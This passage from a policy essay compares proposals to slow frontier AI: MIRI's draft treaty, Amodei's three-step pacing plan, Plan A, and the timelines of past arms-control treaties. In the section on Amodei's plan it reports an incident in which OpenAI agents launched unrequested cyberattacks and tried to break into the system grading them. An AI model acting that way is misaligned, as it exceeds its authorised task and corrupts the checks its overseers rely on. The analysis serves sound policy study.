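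If progress fell in proportion to effort, even the weaker result would make a large difference. At 10 per cent of today's pace, better algorithms would take about 42 years, rather than four, to bring the forbidden level within reach of an unreported run, so even an imperfect ban could be useful. But these figures assume steady progress, and a single important discovery could shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues mention an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

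### How the agreement would end

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. The other members could still attack its AI projects if it then tried to build superintelligence.

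*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes an easier exit. None of the eight existing agreements it surveys has a specific test for when its purpose has been achieved and it can end completely. For AI, an accurate test is hard to verify, and one that is easy to verify, such as a fixed date, may be inaccurate. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is a better guide, but governments could argue endlessly about whether there had been enough.

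The proposal would postpone the argument over when to relax limits on training. Governments would limit training for five years and create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If they could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they had agreed on specific measures. Unlike that convention, the AI agreement would impose limits from the start. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct.

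Governments could sign such an agreement sooner, because they would not first have to decide what counts as safe. But if alignment takes 30 years, as Yudkowsky guessed, seven years would be less than a quarter of the time needed. The proposal suits people who expect safety research to succeed quickly, or who expect governments to renew a treaty that is working. People who think the problem will take decades have reason to prefer MIRI's terms, even if those take longer to negotiate.

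### Will and trust

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should make them act. They may be right, but the argument depends on when leaders will come to understand the danger, which this reasoning does not help to predict.

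Willing governments also need officials who can carry out an agreement. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society Center for China Analysis, points out that neither country has a mature system for governing frontier AI as a matter of national security. In both, several agencies share the responsibility. Bureaucratic capacity may therefore be a more immediate limit than mistrust.

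Some preparation can start before leaders want a halt. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on exported chips, for example by having an auditor direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that the chips are there. The United States could use these checks to enforce its export controls even if no treaty followed.

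A separate objection is that the United States and China don't trust each other. MIRI's draft assumes this mistrust, so each country would run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learned. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible but also unnecessary. Cheating only has to be easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that it isn't worth trying. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, that would require them to slow or pause specified work.

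However, better verification may not always reduce mistrust. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, argues that better analysis of AI monitoring data makes violations easier to detect but also reveals more of what the inspected country wants to keep secret. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use the uncertainty to demand further guarantees.

Inspections do less to answer Aschenbrenner's objection that the advantage from cheating would be too tempting. Scher replies that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because a misaligned one would also kill the people who built it. Leaders who believe this have little reason to cheat, but leaders who think they could control a superintelligence have a very strong reason. The same belief would therefore lead governments both to sign the treaty and to keep it, and a government that signed only under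 pressure, without sharing it, would be a dangerous partner.

The draft does not make cheating as slow as it could. It leaves existing chips intact so that people can keep using current AI, so a government could seize a monitored data centre and begin training at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version because they thought it more politically feasible, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of force to deter cheating.

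### What delay does to verification

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. They admit it becomes less sufficient with time, because more chips spread to more places, governments have longer to build secret facilities, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

Preparation can make this worse, because the public work that speeds up verification also gives potential cheaters advance notice. Scher points out that if governments knew inspectors would come for their chips in a year, one of them might use that year to set up a secret data centre. The draft would address this by having intelligence agencies start locating chips well before the agreement takes effect, but this does not depend on governments cooperating and could itself increase suspicion.

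AI systems that do AI research are a more urgent problem. The draft focuses on stopping new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for running them to advance superintelligence much. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying the companies were close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, inspectors will soon need the more invasive checks on running models that an early halt was meant to avoid. Interviewing a few thousand human researchers would no longer be enough, since anyone with the chips could secretly run copies of an AI researcher. Scher and colleagues warn that verifying that chips are doing only permitted work will become harder and more expensive as AI advances, and may become impossible.

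## The argument for slowing down in steps

The argument for pacing is that a government or company that cannot get a worldwide halt can slow its own work, try to get its nearest competitors to agree to slow theirs, and later use what it learns in a wider agreement. This gives it an alternative to waiting for a halt or stopping its rivals by force. Supporters mostly accept that treaties are slow, but they think smaller measures can start now and make a treaty easier to reach.

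In terms of the inequality, pacing could help in two ways. If outside inspectors were already working inside AI companies when governments began to negotiate, the verification stage would be shorter. Slower progress would also delay the opening of the window, giving governments more time to recognise the danger and bargain.

### A request for tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that IFP cites for its warning that companies are close to automating AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI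 for the company Safe Superintelligence.

The statement's signatories ask only that Washington back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to pause, or even to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. They resemble the "off switch" that MIRI wanted governments to build, but would work more like a brake. Someone who thinks AI should advance at full speed for now could still sign, which may be why so many people at competing companies did.

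These companies asked a government for help because none of them wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, so they all race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

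Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, when it judged that one laboratory could pause immediately but would achieve little by doing so. Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay reproduces the company's reasoning that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. This is true if the next company is close behind and no more careful, but a company with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be ahead.

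### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan in September 2026, after two developments convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

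He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because he did not know what researchers would do with the time. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

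The first of his three steps is to place independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company, with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step alone and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Altman replied in a post that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

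Altman's reply is some evidence for what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its competitors feel pressure to match it. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, so the same pressure may not produce a slowdown. Although evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, Amodei puts them first because companies could not trust each other's promises to slow down unless someone could check that they were kept.

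In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Some of this coordination would need government support, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei says that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

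### From promises to law

Eleven weeks later, in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out its five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
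- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and could block both a release and further training.
- Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above set levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

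Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the fourth principle. Anthropic began with 14 days and may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During those 14 days, the company may still use the new model for safety and security work.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much better the new model is at AI research. The company can go on using the old model in the meantime, so it loses only the difference between the two. Suppose that research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and that the wait lasts *w* days. The wait then sets the company back by

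w × (1 − 1/g) days

If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, a 14-day wait sets the company's research back by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait by 15. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the setbacks grow to 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows ordinary progress only slightly and has more effect when AI is improving itself quickly. It also limits how often a new model can replace the last one in doing research, to 26 times a year with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait.

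This would make a runaway acceleration less likely, but it would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. At 15 days per model, the delays would add up to a year only after about 24 models. Most of the extra time would have to come from the fifth principle, whose effect depends on where the law sets the levels and who decides that safety has kept up.

Anthropic also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect them from theft. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It also began moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them.

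Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead were about to build the first dangerous system, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. The window would open six weeks later but close at the same time, unless the followers slowed down too, so it would be six weeks shorter. Slowing down alone therefore gives governments more time to prevent the first dangerous system but gives the leader less time to deal with the followers.

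### Why not a halt?

Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that AI will bring great benefits in medicine and other fields, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

The last of these reasons separates Amodei most clearly from MIRI. He believes careful work can make the risks very small, in which case the best policy is to go slowly enough to work carefully. But care alone will not be enough if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts they will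 be enough for superintelligence.

### A slowdown that lasts until 2040

Others want a much longer slowdown. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence by ten years. *AI 2040* describes this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 American election, and governments including those of the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They share data about their research so that each can check on the others. From 2030 to 2035, they cap AI's capabilities at the level of the best human experts. They then pause until 2040 to improve alignment and safety before allowing development to continue. Without the agreement, someone would have built superintelligence in 2030.

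Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of regulation the linchpin of the plan, so Plan A needs a treaty, as MIRI's proposal does. MIRI's treaty would stop the development of more capable AI almost immediately, while Plan A's would first let researchers build and study systems as good as top experts. *A short summary of AI 2040* contrasts Plan A with "Plan S", a complete and permanent pause, which the AI Futures Project rejects. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid AI's risks if they want its benefits.

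Plan A would give researchers 11 years between the agreement and the restart, far more than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain but about a third of the 30 years Yudkowsky thought alignment might need. The plan is weakest at the beginning because the agreement comes only a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If AI advanced slightly faster than in the scenario, or negotiations took slightly longer, the plan would fail. Supporters of pacing could reply that measures like Amodei's would widen this margin, which is a good reason to begin them before 2029. Whether the agreement would hold until 2040 depends on how quickly a country that cheated could catch up.

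### Who sets the pace

Many critics of Amodei's plan ask why AI companies should decide how fast AI develops. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead of its competitors when he proposed slowing down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf wants to stop entrusting people like Amodei with so much power, even if their concern is genuine.

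The second step is most open to this objection. If competitors are allowed to agree on how quickly to improve their products, they can use the agreement to protect their profits as well as the public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse and propose a different structure for talks on AI safety.

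Amodei's November proposals answer part of this criticism. Under them, outside testers could stop a training run. States could pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The rules would bind only companies at or near the frontier, so it is hard to argue that they are meant to burden small competitors. But until Congress passes such a law, each company decides for itself how long to wait and when its safeguards are good enough.

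### Whether slowing helps China

According to Parekh, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei thinks that slowing down by a year or two would make a large difference, but if the democracies did this and China did not, China would catch up or take the lead. The second step can therefore provide only part of that time unless something also slows China.

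Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip exports, which he hopes will preserve the American lead while the democracies slow down. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. It may well be large enough for a delay of a few months, but a delay of two years would need very effective controls or China's agreement. The controls could make that agreement harder to get, since Amodei would be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind.

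Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He says a slightly better model does not guarantee military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances, among other things. If AI became so powerful that none of these mattered, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Someone persuaded by this can accept a longer slowdown, because falling a few months behind would be less disastrous.

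The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to a June essay by Amodei, argues that risks on the scale he describes require governance beyond a single coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Both would take longer to create than an agreement among a few democracies. But an agreement that leaves out China cannot stop dangerous AI from spreading there, so the coalition can only be a temporary measure.

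### Whether the steps are large enough

Many people in AI safety think Anthropic's measures are too small. On the day the company's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

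Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the race to the top. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the field. Anthropic's example therefore encourages its competitors to build more powerful AI as well as to adopt better safety practices. If those practices are inadequate for superintelligence, as Mowshowitz believes, they don't justify the acceleration. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks the effect is weaker.

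Anthropic adopted 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90, and the gap suggests how far a company will go alone. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this gap, and Amodei can fairly answer that this is why he wants a law. The small voluntary steps are useful mainly if they help bring about larger compulsory ones. They could also make compulsory steps less likely, if governments conclude that the companies already have the problem under control.

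### Preparing for diffusion

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much weight both AI companies and their critics give to the speed of AI progress. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, even if AI designs new drugs very quickly, the drugs still need clinical trials that take years.

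They also doubt that AI is close to doing research on its own. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. But AI could still greatly speed up research that people direct. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

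Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work after diffusion. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected of these defences. As a small example, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, largely with its own models. If banks, hospitals and power companies did the same, an AI system attacking them would have fewer weaknesses to exploit, no matter who built it.

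A country can build such defences without China's consent and without attacking anyone, and it benefits from them even if the danger turns out to be smaller than people fear. But resilience also has to be built in time, and the institutions that would have to prepare are the ones that Kapoor and colleagues describe as slow to change. Resilience would also not satisfy people who accept Yudkowsky's first premise, because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to overcome any defence that people could build.

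## How long arms-control agreements have taken

The arguments for a treaty and for pacing both depend on governments agreeing quickly, but their supporters offer little evidence that governments can. MIRI put no dates on the steps toward its treaty, and Plan A simply places its agreement in 2029. The best evidence comes from earlier agreements, most of them about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

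Historians often measure how long a treaty took from the first talks to the signature. For AI, the date of the first inspections matters more than the date of signature, because the inequality also includes verification.

| Agreement | First serious proposal | Talks began | Signed | In force | First inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (international control of atomic energy) | June 1946 | June 1946 | never | never | none |
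| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | April 1962 | 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | none |
| Partial Test Ban (no nuclear tests except underground) | mid-1950s | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | none |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (no new nuclear powers) | 1958 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | about 1972 |
| SALT I (limits on long-range nuclear missiles) | 1967 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | none |
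| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | none |
| INF Treaty (no medium-range land-based missiles) | 1979 | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 |
| START (cuts in long-range nuclear weapons) | May 1982 | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | by 1972 | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (no nuclear tests at all) | mid-1950s | January 1994, after a failed attempt from 1958 | September 1996 | not in force | none |
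| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | March 1985 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | none |

Only four of the eleven agreements have led to inspections. Inspectors started work almost 7 years after the first talks under the INF Treaty, about 7 under the NPT, almost 13 under START and 17 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an AI agreement moved as fast as the INF Treaty, inspections would start more than four years after a two-year window had closed.

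Most of the quicker agreements required less of their members. SALT I took two and a half years, but each side checked the other only from outside its territory, mainly with satellites. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention in about three years by leaving out inspections, and it still has none.

The US-Soviet hotline required even less of the two sides, since neither gave up a weapon. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States first suggested it in April 1962 as part of a plan for general disarmament. The Soviet Union added a similar proposal to its own plan that July but would not separate it from the rest. In December, the United States proposed the hotline again, among several measures that the two sides could adopt together or separately. They signed an agreement on the hotline alone in June 1963, and it took effect the same day.

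Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took only nine months, but it became binding more than 14 years after the first warning about CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* recounts that two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs were harming the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 allowed the UN's environment programme to open talks on a protocol, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Of the terms in the inequality, recognition took up most of the 14 years and negotiation very little.

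### The Partial Test Ban

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. Their governments had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests for eight years.

Public fear of radioactive fallout grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. Five countries began talks at the United Nations in May 1955, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. For the first few years, the United States would discuss testing only as part of a broader agreement. In August 1957 it offered a package that also covered the production of nuclear weapons, existing stockpiles and conventional forces, which the Soviet Union rejected (Delcoigne (1973), in *The Test Ban Treaty*).

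The three nuclear powers began negotiating over nuclear testing as a separate issue in 1958. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect a secret test. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could identify 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union wanted a veto over their visits.

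The negotiators came close to a nuclear test ban in the spring of 1960. They had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris in May. But Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane on 1 May, and the leaders did not reach a deal.

By early 1963, according to an official history from the LBJ Library (2025), the United States and Britain were proposing seven inspections a year and seven automatic monitoring stations, while the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections and three stations. President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not change his offer. Khrushchev later wrote that if inspectors had come in, "they would have discovered that we were in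 a relatively weak position". A compromise on the number of inspections would not have solved this problem, because even a few would have revealed the weakness.

The negotiators eventually dropped inspections from the treaty. In April 1959, the United States and Britain had suggested limiting a first agreement to tests that were easy to detect from a distance. In August 1962, they proposed a text that banned all tests except underground ones, without inspections. The Soviet Union rejected a partial ban three times before Khrushchev changed his position on 2 July 1963 (Arms Control Association, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, 2013).

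Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. On the first day, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections, and the American and British envoys replied that they would accept a partial ban without inspections. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, ministers signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it on 24 September. The treaty took effect on 10 October, 87 days after the talks began. These dates come from the *Editorial Note* published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

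Khrushchev's reasons for agreeing to the test ban had little to do with fallout. W. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, thought he mainly wanted to isolate China, which was quarrelling with him and intended to build its own bomb. Michael Wright, a British delegate to the earlier talks, thought the shock of the Cuban missile crisis mattered more. An AI agreement might also depend on motives that have little to do with AI, which would make its timing hard to forecast.

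People who think a treaty could come in time can fairly cite this case, since willing leaders agreed on one and brought it into force in less than three months. But they already had a draft that was almost a year old and negotiators who had spent years on the subject. In an article published alongside Delcoigne's, Wright concluded that diplomats should keep narrowing their differences even when the work seems pointless, so that they are ready when leaders change their minds.

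Later treaties seem to have followed the same pattern. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) examines ten treaties and draws on interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts. In most cases, people had worked on definitions and verification methods for years, sometimes decades, before formal negotiations began. This supports MIRI's decision to publish a draft before any government was ready to sign it.

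The case is less encouraging about verification. The negotiators finished quickly because they left out underground tests, whose verification had delayed them, and the superpowers went on testing underground. Governments did not complete a treaty banning those tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

An AI agreement could use the same shortcut by covering only the data centres that satellites can easily see and leaving out smaller sites, as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. This might be useful for a few years, but as compute requirements fell, developers could do more and more at those smaller sites.

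### A treaty with inspectors

The INF Treaty is better evidence for supporters of an AI treaty because it included thorough inspections. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

President Reagan offered in November 1981 to give up the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks two years later, and there were none in 1984, according to the US Department of Defense. When negotiations resumed in March 1985, the two governments tied them to the talks on long-range weapons and space defences.

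In October 1986, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in principle. On 28 February 1987, it announced it was ready for a separate agreement on medium-range missiles, and four days later the United States presented a full draft with detailed verification rules. The two leaders signed the treaty in December. Inspectors began work the following July, 16 months after the Soviet announcement.

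The United States created an agency in January 1988 to run inspections under the INF Treaty, more than four months before the Senate approved the treaty, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. By May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Sixteen months would fit inside a two-year window, but it doesn't include the time the two governments took to become willing to agree, or the earlier years they spent learning each other's positions. Missiles are also easier to count than training runs, and if Aschenbrenner is right, cheating on an AI agreement would be far more tempting than hiding a few missiles was.

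START suggests that even then, willingness was not enough to produce a quick agreement. The same two governments negotiated it in the same set of talks as the INF Treaty, but signed it more than three and a half years later. One likely reason is that INF abolished a class of missiles, while START reduced several kinds of weapon to agreed numbers. Inspectors can establish that a ban has been violated by finding one missile, but to check a numerical limit they have to know how many weapons there are. A halt to large AI training runs has some advantage over a cap on capabilities for a similar reason, since measuring how capable a model is would be harder than establishing that no such runs are taking place.

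The hotline, the Partial Test Ban and the INF Treaty all moved quickly once negotiators separated them from a larger package. Splitting up an AI agreement may be harder. MIRI's draft treaty combines limits on chips, training and research because MIRI thinks each would fail without the others. If that is right, removing the hardest part to save time might leave negotiators with a treaty that does not work.

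### Between signature and entry into force

The INF Treaty entered into force less than six months after its signature. START took more than three years, largely because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years.

In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. That treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up indefinitely.

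*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines why states sign agreements and then fail to ratify them, using a database of 128 arms-control agreements at Uppsala University in Sweden. In that database, about a quarter of the signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales, had not ratified it. More recent United Nations records put the number at 25 out of 143.

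Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested whether the gap was larger for agreements with more verification, with procedures to enforce compliance and settle disputes, or with many parties instead of two. None of these had a statistically significant effect. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, if anything. The researchers suspect that domestic politics is the main cause of the gap, although their evidence for this comes from individual cases and earlier research. They also point out that the longer a treaty waits, the more likely a new government is to take office and change the country's position.

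This is mildly good news for people who want strict inspections, since there is no sign that they discourage states from ratifying. But the analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it counted how many states ratified, not how long they took. It also reports no test of the rules for entry into force, which can matter, as the Comprehensive Test Ban shows. A high ratification rate for an AI treaty would mean little if the United States or China did not ratify it.

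Governments have several legal ways to act before ratification:

- **They can make a political agreement instead of a treaty.** The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form to avoid a Senate vote, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note. The disadvantage is that the next president can leave as easily as the last one joined, and President Trump did so.
- **They can apply a treaty provisionally,** which means that they agree to follow all or part of it before it enters into force. International law allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally stop by telling the others that it does not intend to ratify.
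- **They can build the inspection system early.** The Bristol AI Safety Centre, in a report on how long an AI agreement might take, points out that governments set up a commission to prepare verification of the Comprehensive Test Ban in the same year they signed it. The commission has since built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, although the treaty is still not in force.
- **They can put a date in the treaty.** The text of the Montreal Protocol, which the Centre for International Law reproduces, named 1 January 1989 as the day it would take effect, provided that enough countries had ratified it. Britain ratified with 16 days to spare, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

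Applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, can save years. Governments signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992 to allow unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. It entered into force only in 2002, but its members applied some provisions from the start, and its oversight commission began work in 1992. In 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes and promised to apply it immediately. Inspectors reached Damascus 17 days later. They could move so fast because their organisation already existed. However, Syria's declaration of its weapons later turned out to be incomplete.

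Governments can also restrain themselves without any written agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, and did not resume for nearly three years. A similar pause by AI developers or governments could outlast a two-year window. But France, which had made no such promise, began testing in 1960, and the nuclear pause ended in September 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed tests during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. States can also coordinate export controls without a treaty, through informal supplier groups.

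### Law in seventeen days

The Security Council can avoid ratification. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and deny them refuge. States had 90 days to report what they had done.

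The Council could do this because the United Nations Charter lets it impose binding duties on all members when it finds a threat to peace. This power could also bind countries that refuse to join an AI treaty. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous training runs, they could ask the Council to extend the limits to everyone else within weeks. But both countries are among the Council's five permanent members, each of which has a veto, so the Council could not impose limits on either against its will. An AI agreement would also require the major powers to give up something they value, which the resolution did not.

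Adopting a rule is also much quicker than making states obey it. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, warned that many states would change as little as they could, and that the committee overseeing Resolution 1373 could monitor compliance but not enforce it. The resolution therefore shows that N and E can be close to zero in an emergency, but it provides little evidence about V.

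### Fewer agreements with inspectors

Governments may also have become less willing to accept inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counts the agreements in the same Uppsala database that let an independent body check compliance. States made 17 of these in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the last two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Almost 40 per cent of the agreements in the database have no oversight of any kind.

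Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that this condition disappeared after the Cold War. If trust is necessary, the prospects for an agreement between the United States and China are poor. But the negotiators Bennett interviewed thought that trust helps without being essential, because states join arms-control treaties out of self-interest. The INF Treaty gives their view some support, since the two sides demanded such detailed inspections because they did not trust each other. Still, the recent record is a reason to expect an AI agreement to take longer than similar agreements did around 1990.

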